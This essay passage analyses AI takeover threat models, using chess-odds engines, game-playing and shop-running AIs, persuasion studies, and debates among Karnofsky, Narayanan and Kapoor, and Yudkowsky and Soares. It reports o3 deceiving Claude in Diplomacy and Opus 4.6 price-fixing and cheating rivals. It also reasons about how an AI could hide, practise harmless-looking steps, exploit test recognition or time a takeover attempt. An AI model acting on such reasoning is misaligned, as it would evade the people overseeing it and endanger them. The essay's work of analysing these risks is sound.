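The classical games are the most surprising, because the players had 90 minutes each and prize money to play for. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once on a home computer. Even with an extra rook, players won only when the website Lichess rated their moves at least 97 percent accurate, and some lost with 90 to 92 percent.

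Xiong was the only player to win the contest in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), but he lost more games than he won on his first day. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the two speeds, and beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. Kaufman writes that Leela often kept the position closed, so that its opponents couldn't make progress without giving back some of their extra material.

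These results contradict the specific prediction about a missing queen, at least in fast chess. Kaufman estimates that a person now needs to be nearly as strong as an International Master, the title below grandmaster, to break even in blitz against Leela when it starts without its queen. That level is more than a thousand points above titotal's rating.

Human players regain much of the advantage when they have more time to think. Starting without a rook, Leela performed like a player rated about 2909 in blitz against leading grandmasters, but only about 2321 in the classical games. Kaufman estimates that in classical chess, Leela would break even without a rook against a player rated about 2400, and without a knight against one rated about 2600. A grandmaster with an extra queen and two hours to think would almost certainly win.

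A handicap is also worth more to a player who knows how to use it. titotal quotes an estimate by Kaufman that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an International Master, about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Humanity's resources would likewise help less against an AI if governments used them badly.

### Playing for mistakes

Much of the improvement came from changing what the engine assumes about its opponent. An ordinary engine looks for the best move against perfect replies. A side that is a queen down loses to perfect replies whatever move it makes, so this search doesn't help much in choosing one.

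*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes a remedy. The engine briefly searches the opponent's possible replies, weights each by how promising it looks, and then freezes those weights. As it searches deeper, it still models the opponent as choosing replies according to those weights, even when the deeper search shows that some of them are mistakes. The engine therefore favors positions in which natural moves lose.

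Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against the same opponent:

| Positions examined per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, giving the engine more time eventually made it play worse, because its search assumed the opponent would defend better and better. Extra time kept helping with Joshi's search, which raised the engine's rating by about 150 points in online games against people.

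So titotal's games with Stockfish showed less about the limits of skill than they seemed to. Stockfish calculated extremely well but wasn't designed to exploit a weak opponent. Estimates based on a machine built for even contests are likely to understate how far intelligence can make up for missing resources.

None of this required long-range prediction of what one person would do. Leela's advantage comes from estimating well which positions people find difficult and creating many of them until one works. This is closer to a swindler sending a million emails than to the boxed AI relying on a single remark.

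### Contests that nobody could win

In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel uses a handicapped chess game to argue that superintelligence isn't dangerous. He imagines a player who is a hundred times smarter than any human but has only a king and pawns. Even a casual opponent would win by trading off the pawns one by one. Hoel compares this to the Kobayashi Maru, a training exercise in *Star Trek* that no cadet can win.

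Hoel thinks a 30-second head start would probably be enough for great human StarCraft players to win consistently, because thinking faster doesn't make a player's factories build faster. His last example is a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent has to defeat all nations without dying. He compares it to starting StarCraft with a single drone when the opponent's bases already cover the map, and asks how a superintelligence could win such a game if it "can’t even predict the weather for next week".

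Hoel is right that such positions exist. No trick saves a bare king against a king and queen if the opponent knows the basic method. But people have been poor judges of how large a disadvantage makes a position hopeless. A decade ago, few chess players would have believed that an engine could start without its queen and beat a master at blitz. Hoel offers no test of the 30-second estimate, and the number of bases on the map isn't evidence about how well their owners would cooperate.

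One of Hoel's readers replies that nobody needs to predict next week's weather if their plan works in any weather. The same reader notes that Alexander and Genghis Khan, who came closest to conquering the world, started with large resources, which fits Hoel's view better than the reader's.

The bigger difference from chess is that in the real world, a player who starts with little can earn money, hire people and find allies. In chess, a missing queen can be replaced only by getting a pawn across the whole board, and the opponent's pieces never change sides. titotal lists secret information, new technology and betrayal as things that favor the more intelligent side. But an AI discovered early might still depend on people for electricity and computers, and titotal says it would be hard to use intelligence to stop a missile already heading for the server farm.

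Another reader replies to titotal that a capable AI would not let itself be discovered early. The question then becomes how well the AI can hide, rather than how strong it is. Chess provides no evidence about hiding because both players see the whole board.

### Bluffing and bargaining

AI had already beaten people at several games involving hidden information or negotiation before the current generation of language models. In 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals at two-player poker. It calculated a strategy, including how often to bluff, that an opponent could hardly exploit even with time to study it, so it didn't have to guess their cards correctly. The match lasted 120,000 hands because luck would have hidden the program's advantage over one evening.

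In 2022 DeepMind's DeepNash won 84 percent of its games against expert players of Stratego, a board game in which each side hides the identity of its 40 pieces. The same year, Meta's Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private and can break their promises. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game. Both programs did well despite hidden information and unpredictable people, but each could play only one game, which had fixed rules and which it had practiced extensively.

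Language models can play such games without special training. In 2025 the media company Every had models play Diplomacy against one another. In one game, OpenAI's o3 persuaded Claude Opus 4 to abandon an ally by promising a four-way draw, which the rules didn't allow. It then turned on Claude and won.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models act as leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). When the stakes were low, Claude Sonnet 4 built trust by mostly doing what it had announced, but once they rose, it went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline but three-quarters of its games with one.

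The models in both experiments could deceive opponents and plan around what those opponents expected. But they played only against other models, so the results don't show whether they would outmaneuver a diplomat or a general.

### Running a shop

Running a business is closer to Barak and Edelman's example of the AI chief executive. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine to run. The models had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried ended with $844. But every model failed badly in some runs, for example because it misread a delivery date and never recovered.

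Newer models have done better in a harder version of the test. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 finished a simulated year with about $8,000, though the company thinks a good strategy could earn about $63,000. In a version where several models compete, Opus 4.6 arranged a price-fixing deal, sent rivals to expensive suppliers and charged a high markup to a competitor that had run out of stock.

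Real customers were harder to handle. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month and lost money. Employees talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it paid. A later version with newer models and better tools mostly made a profit. But when the Wall Street Journal installed an AI-run shop in its newsroom in late 2025, journalists persuaded it to give away its stock, including a PlayStation.

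In these tests, ordinary people outmaneuvered the AI, partly because many of them could try different tricks and only one had to work. Attackers usually have that advantage, and an AI with many copies could have it too. The shops also show that skill at running a simulated business doesn't automatically carry over to one with inventive customers, as Reed would expect. The shops were small, and the models that ran them are old by the standards of late 2026.

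### First drafts

Epoch AI has tested current models on its own everyday work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, where its staff know what a good result looks like. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Benchmark scores are therefore an unreliable guide to how a model would do in a contest outside the benchmarks.

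Hong found that the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. In a contest, a strategist with these habits would be predictable and slow to notice that a plan was failing, and feedback wouldn't help if the strategist mistook the failure for success.

Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center, a fairly well-defined technical task, while results were worse on research tasks that called for more judgment. Barak and Edelman might see this as support for their contrast between engineers and executives. But Epoch's employees can plan a research project well, so the failures show what present models lack rather than a limit on what any intelligence could do. The average score rose by 17 points between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, which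 were released weeks apart.

### Persuasion

An AI with few resources could compensate by persuading people to use theirs on its behalf. Barak and Edelman are skeptical, writing that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows how little an advantage in intelligence helps.

Adults are easier to persuade, at least on some subjects. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Canvassers persuade people for a living, so the result is evidence against the idea that humans are already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve. It doesn't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose prediction was about persuading people to act against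 their own interest. Giving to charity costs money, but most donors don't regret it, so it isn't clearly against their interest.

Hidden persuasion looks much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot. Whenever a certain economic policy came up, it argued against the user's view without revealing that it was trying to persuade. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

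The difference matters for an AI that has to stay hidden, because the effective method is visible. People who notice a campaign can answer it, ban it or run their own. The covert chatbot may also have done badly because it waited for the subject to come up. One that steered conversations toward the policy might have changed more minds, though its users would have been more likely to notice.

A one-point shift among millions of voters can decide a close election. But neither experiment included a rival using the same technology. If two parties can both use the most persuasive AI, much of their effort will cancel out, and the party with more money or a better case may win as before. The AI would be unopposed only if it could reach people whom nobody else was trying to persuade, or if the systems on both sides were secretly working toward the same goal.

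## Which AI catastrophe scenarios depend on prediction

An AI that quietly swayed an election would need to know how voters react on average, but not what any one of them will do. Other imagined catastrophes would take far more foresight, and some would take none at all. Chaos, unlisted possibilities and the need for experiments therefore hold back some scenarios much more than others:

| Scenario | Chaos | Unlisted possibilities | Need for experiments |
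|---|---|---|---|
| A long chain of exact manipulations | Almost rules it out | Very strong limit | Strong limit, since nobody can rehearse it |
| A campaign that watches results and adjusts | Weak limit | Moderate limit | Moderate limit, since it can learn on the way |
| Human-level AIs in huge numbers | Weak limit | Moderate limit | Weak limit if existing technology is enough |
| A new technology that decides the conflict | Depends on the technology | Strong limit | Strong limit |
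| Accident, misuse or careless competition | No protection | Adds to the danger | No protection |

### One long chain or many short steps

In AI Impacts' story, a boxed AI makes a single remark that leads step by step to lethal nanomachines. Its plan requires a long chain of exact manipulations. If such a plan has 30 steps and each works 80 percent of the time, the whole plan works about once in 800 attempts. Each step would have to work 97.7 percent of the time for the plan to have a 50 percent chance of success. A smarter planner can improve those odds only up to the limit that chaos sets, and the later steps lie beyond the prediction horizon.

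A planner who can watch and adjust doesn't need every step to work the first time. What matters is whether a failed step gives the plan away. Suppose the planner can repeat a failed step as often as necessary, but each failure has a probability e of exposing the plan and ending it. If an attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of completing the step is s/(s + (1 − s)e). For a plan with 30 steps, that gives:

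| Chance that a failure exposes the plan | Plan succeeds if attempts work 80% of the time | Plan succeeds if attempts work 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 99% |
| 10% | 48% | 94% |
| 50% | 3% | 74% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 55% |

Superhuman skill adds little when failures are nearly always harmless, because even the weaker planner usually succeeds, but it makes an enormous difference when half of all failures expose the plan. The calculation leaves out other events that could block the whole campaign. It also assumes that opponents don't react to failures that don't expose the plan, but people who notice a few odd incidents will probably watch more closely, which makes later failures more dangerous to the planner.

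### Numbers instead of foresight

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues that AIs no smarter than people could overpower humanity. He does not address why they would want to. He assumes that for some reason people keep building AIs that work together against humanity, and considers what would happen next.

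Training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Suppose training takes 10³⁰ operations and each finished copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computing used for training could run about 310 million copies for a year (10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁷)). Karnofsky, using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, also arrives at several hundred million. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces and reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each computer.

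This scenario doesn't require any forecast that a person couldn't make. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people are already close to the limit in political forecasting and persuasion, the AIs would still have the advantage of numbers.

Karnofsky considers three objections. People could switch off the servers, but a large population of AIs would probably find servers that are safe from shutdown, for example by recruiting human allies. Different companies and governments would have their own AIs, but this balance of power doesn't help if those AIs cooperate with one another. There would probably be warning signs, but civil wars have them too, and people can still start fighting quickly when they see a chance to win together.

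The second reply depends most on the essay's opening assumption. If AIs from rival companies have different goals, one of them may gain more by reporting a plot than by joining it. The little evidence available is mixed. In Andon Labs' simulated vending business, Claude Opus 4.6 arranged a price-fixing deal with its competitors but also cheated them.

Having many copies of a model may also help less than one would expect from the comparison with an army. The copies share the same blind spots, so a trick that fools one may fool them all. Three hundred million people know different things, and they can do physical work.

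### A technology that has to work almost untested

In some scenarios, the AI develops a technology so powerful that whoever has it wins. The need for experiments is a serious obstacle to these scenarios. Bostrom gives the example of microscopic robots, and Lee objects that developing them might take years of trial and error and equipment as expensive as the machines that make advanced computer chips. People would have to supply much of the labor, and they would want to know what they were helping to build.

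Discussing the same essay with readers, Lee gives the example of a rocket. A million AIs thinking a hundred times as fast as people could design one much sooner than human engineers, but somebody would still have to build and test it. A simulation can't fully replace the test, partly because a supplier might deliver a part that doesn't match its specifications.

One reader replies that engineers get even new skyscraper designs right the first time, because they have good models of how buildings behave. The reader adds that a superintelligence could still run tests, as long as it needed few enough and did them quickly enough to stay ahead of people.

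The skyscraper is a good example for mature technologies, such as aircraft wings, which have a long record of measurements. A technology that would decide a conflict because nobody else has anything like it is less likely to have such a record.

*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives an example of a wrong prediction in a newer field. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo, which its designers expected to explode with the force of 6 million tons of TNT. The actual force was 15 million tons. The designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation and caused an international incident.

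This surprise made the bomb more destructive, so a planner who only wanted destruction might not have minded. But an AI that needs power plants and computers afterwards has to care how far the damage spreads. A test that goes wrong on that scale also won't stay secret.

### Harm without a plan

An AI can cause harm by accident without outwitting anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in the test data often meant the doctor had already recognized the sepsis. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot misbehaved in long conversations because its developers apparently hadn't expected people to chat for more than a few turns.

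In cases of misuse, a person chooses the goal and uses an AI for some of the work. Each part of the work can look innocent. For example, a request for a persuasive email can be worded the same way whether the email is for a marketing campaign or a fraud.

Competition can make both problems worse if companies cut back on safety to get ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such races have been common in industries from steamboats to meatpacking, and that regulation has ended them by making companies pay for the harm they cause. They also find that the safer self-driving car companies have done better in the market. But their analysis leaves out military AI, where governments may be least willing to slow down.

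Limits on prediction don't protect people from accidents. If complex systems behave in ways that no intelligence can foresee, people should expect more accidents, including some in systems that passed every test.

### Does the skeptical argument prove too much?

For scenarios in which an AI does need to plan, defenders of the alarmed view have a general reply to the argument from chaos. They point out that it would work just as well with people in place of AI:

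1. Achieving goals in the world takes prediction.
2. Chaotic systems are common, and nobody can predict them for long.

**Conclusion:** People can't achieve much in the world.

The conclusion is false. People crossed oceans and wiped out smallpox without being able to forecast next month's weather. They found the parts of the world that are predictable and used feedback to control some of the parts that aren't.

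A skeptic can answer that people have already found most of the useful regularities, so what remains is mostly noise. This is hard to establish. The argument has to leave room for further human progress, which nearly everyone expects. It also has to account for every way of avoiding a chaotic system or stabilizing it, as a vibrating pivot stabilizes an upside-down pendulum. Without such an argument, people can only guess how much predictable structure is still unused, and there is no obvious reason to guess that little is left.

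There is also no obvious reason to assume that people have missed a great deal in every field. AI's results in mathematics show that people had missed much there, but the best models in the Fragile Families contest hardly beat a model that used only four facts. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* concludes from research on human expertise that the limits to prediction are real, but that AI could still improve substantially on people and perhaps master fields that are now too hard for them.

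Even if much structure remains undiscovered, an AI would have to find it before people do. Smallpox vaccination began in 1796 but didn't eradicate the disease until the 1970s. This shows that people can eradicate a disease in an unpredictable world, but not that anyone could have done it in a month.

### Having to win the first time

Human progress also differs from a takeover because people could fail repeatedly and try again. Edison could keep testing filaments after a hundred had failed, since no opponent was trying to stop him. An AI that tries to seize power and fails has shown its intentions to opponents who can shut it down, change their defenses and warn others. Its situation matches the bottom row of the table of 30-step plans, where any failure ends the plan. The skeptic's objection applies to very few human achievements, so human progress doesn't refute it.

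One reply is that an AI could practice the harmless-looking parts of its plan during ordinary work, so that only the last few steps have to succeed the first time. It could also wait until it expected to win easily. But waiting is risky if developers keep building stronger AIs with different goals. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* suggests that an AI in this position might attempt a takeover with only a 10 percent chance of success, because it doesn't expect a better chance later. A failed attempt might warn people before they face an AI that would almost certainly win.

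Another reply is that people have to win every time. A comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* points out that even if the first sufficiently capable AI is safe, every later one has to be safe too, or something has to stop it. Suppose each attempt at a takeover has a 10 percent chance of success. If people learned nothing from the failures, the chance that at least one of seven attempts succeeds would be 52 percent. If they learned enough from each failure to halve the next attempt's chance, the chance of at least one success would never exceed about 19 percent, however many attempts there were.

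How much people would learn depends partly on how long they have. In the discussion of *The Problem*, one participant estimates that three years of working with nearly human-level AIs before superintelligence arrives would make a takeover about a third as likely.

### Defenders can't foresee everything either

People trying to prevent a catastrophe also face limits on prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares' Stockfish example implies that these people can't list a superintelligence's moves in advance and block them one by one. Some things remain foreseeable, though. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that the physics of energy production is so well understood that even a superintelligence would probably build something people had at least considered. But people could foresee what kind of power plant an AI might want and still have little idea how it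 would get one.

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the website of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no safe test of an AI can reproduce the conditions that matter. Developers can safely test only an AI that couldn't defeat them if it tried, but they then have to rely on the result for an AI that could. Suppose someone puts a colleague named Bob in charge of a small town to find out whether he would make a trustworthy dictator. Bob may behave well because the townspeople can still throw him out, so the test reveals little about what he would do with an army.

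Test statistics can't guarantee how an AI will behave when it has a real chance to take over. If an AI passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 0.3 percent, since an AI that failed more often would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing them all. But this holds only for situations like the tests, and an AI that can recognize a test may behave differently outside one. Testers can stage a fake chance to take over, but this works only on an AI they can still fool.

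*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) compares the problem with space probes, which engineers can't reach after launch. NASA designed its Viking 1 lander to accept new software by radio so that people on Earth could correct mistakes. In 1982, NASA sent an update to improve how the lander managed its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact, so it couldn't send a correction.

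An opponent makes the problem harder. France built the Maginot Line, a chain of border fortifications, using what it had learned in the First World War. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest, where the French had expected any advance to be slow. Yudkowsky accepts that France had learned from experience and NASA from earlier probes, but the lessons weren't good enough for the new conditions, and neither could start again.

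Commenters on the essay mostly accept that there will be a first critical try, but they disagree about how much people can learn beforehand. One says this is a quantitative question that the historical examples can't settle, and that earlier AIs might do much of the safety research. First attempts in new conditions sometimes succeed. Viking 1 worked on Mars for six years before the update that ended its mission.

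The same examples suggest that an AI would also have trouble planning a takeover. Its plan would be as untested as a new space probe, and its opponents might surprise it as Germany surprised France. Yudkowsky thinks good engineers succeed under such conditions mainly by refusing projects they don't understand well enough. A careful AI could follow the same rule and wait for an easy opportunity. People could also follow it by not building superintelligence yet, as he and Soares recommend.

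### Resilience or alarm

Lee, Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can foresee how AI will go wrong, but they draw a different conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which they define, following earlier work on technology policy, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". A society that can't predict the next shock can still limit the damage by requiring companies to report accidents, protecting whistleblowers, securing its infrastructure and giving defenders good AI tools. For example, an email filter that stops fraud works whether a criminal or a rogue AI wrote the message.

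Narayanan and Kapoor think the important question is how much power an AI has, rather than how intelligent it is. An AI that can't move money or change its own permissions can't do much damage, even with a brilliant plan. Developers can give each system only the access it needs, monitor it, and add switches that stop it automatically when something looks wrong. Companies will have reason to do this, because an unreliable system loses them money. In this view, an AI has to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some leading models have already shown deceptive behavior, but they regard this as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

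Lee also draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners would fail because the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people. Lee thinks the knowledge AIs need will also be scattered. Rocket companies will have the best AI for designing rockets, and armies and arms makers are unlikely to share what they know with a rogue AI. Lee accepts that AIs may eventually surpass people at almost every mental task, but expects many competing AIs instead of one that rules the world.

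This is a strong case because it doesn't depend on AI staying weak or on anyone forecasting what it will do. Barriers that fail for different reasons are a sensible defense against dangers nobody has identified. The case is weaker if the barriers can fail together. For example, if most companies use the same few models to guard their systems, a single flaw or a secret agreement among the AIs could disable many defenses at once. The danger of relying on a few models is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful AI to be widely available.

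Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any arrangement of this kind, including one in which several superintelligences police one another, still has to work the first time. People made aircraft and factories safer by studying disasters that left most people alive. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence kills everyone, nobody will be left to improve the defenses. This argument also works without a precise forecast, because it requires only a real chance that safeguards that worked on weaker AIs will fail on stronger ones, and that the failure will be too large to survive.

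The two sides agree that people can't foresee much, but they disagree about whether people will survive their early mistakes and have time to learn from them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. Electric power took nearly 40 years to do much for factory productivity, because owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work. If AI gains power that slowly, each failure should be only somewhat worse than the one before. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to become able to defeat humanity at some point, after which earlier experience may no longer apply.

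*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes about AI's future are largely philosophical disagreements about how technology changes, rather than factual ones about the technology. That fits the comparison with electricity, since no measurement can show that AI must follow the same path. But part of the disagreement is factual, because researchers can measure whether a safeguard that works on one generation of models still works on the next, and how quickly companies give AI control of money and machines. Steady results would support the case for resilience, though Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that none of those models was yet able to defeat humanity.

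Governments have to choose policies before the question is settled, and some that would help on one view would do harm on the other. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that releasing powerful models for anyone to download could strengthen defenders against ordinary threats, but could also make a superintelligence harder to control. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but a single leak or failure would then do more damage. Narayanan and Kapoor see less conflict over early warning systems, accident reports and better-protected infrastructure, which would help on either view.
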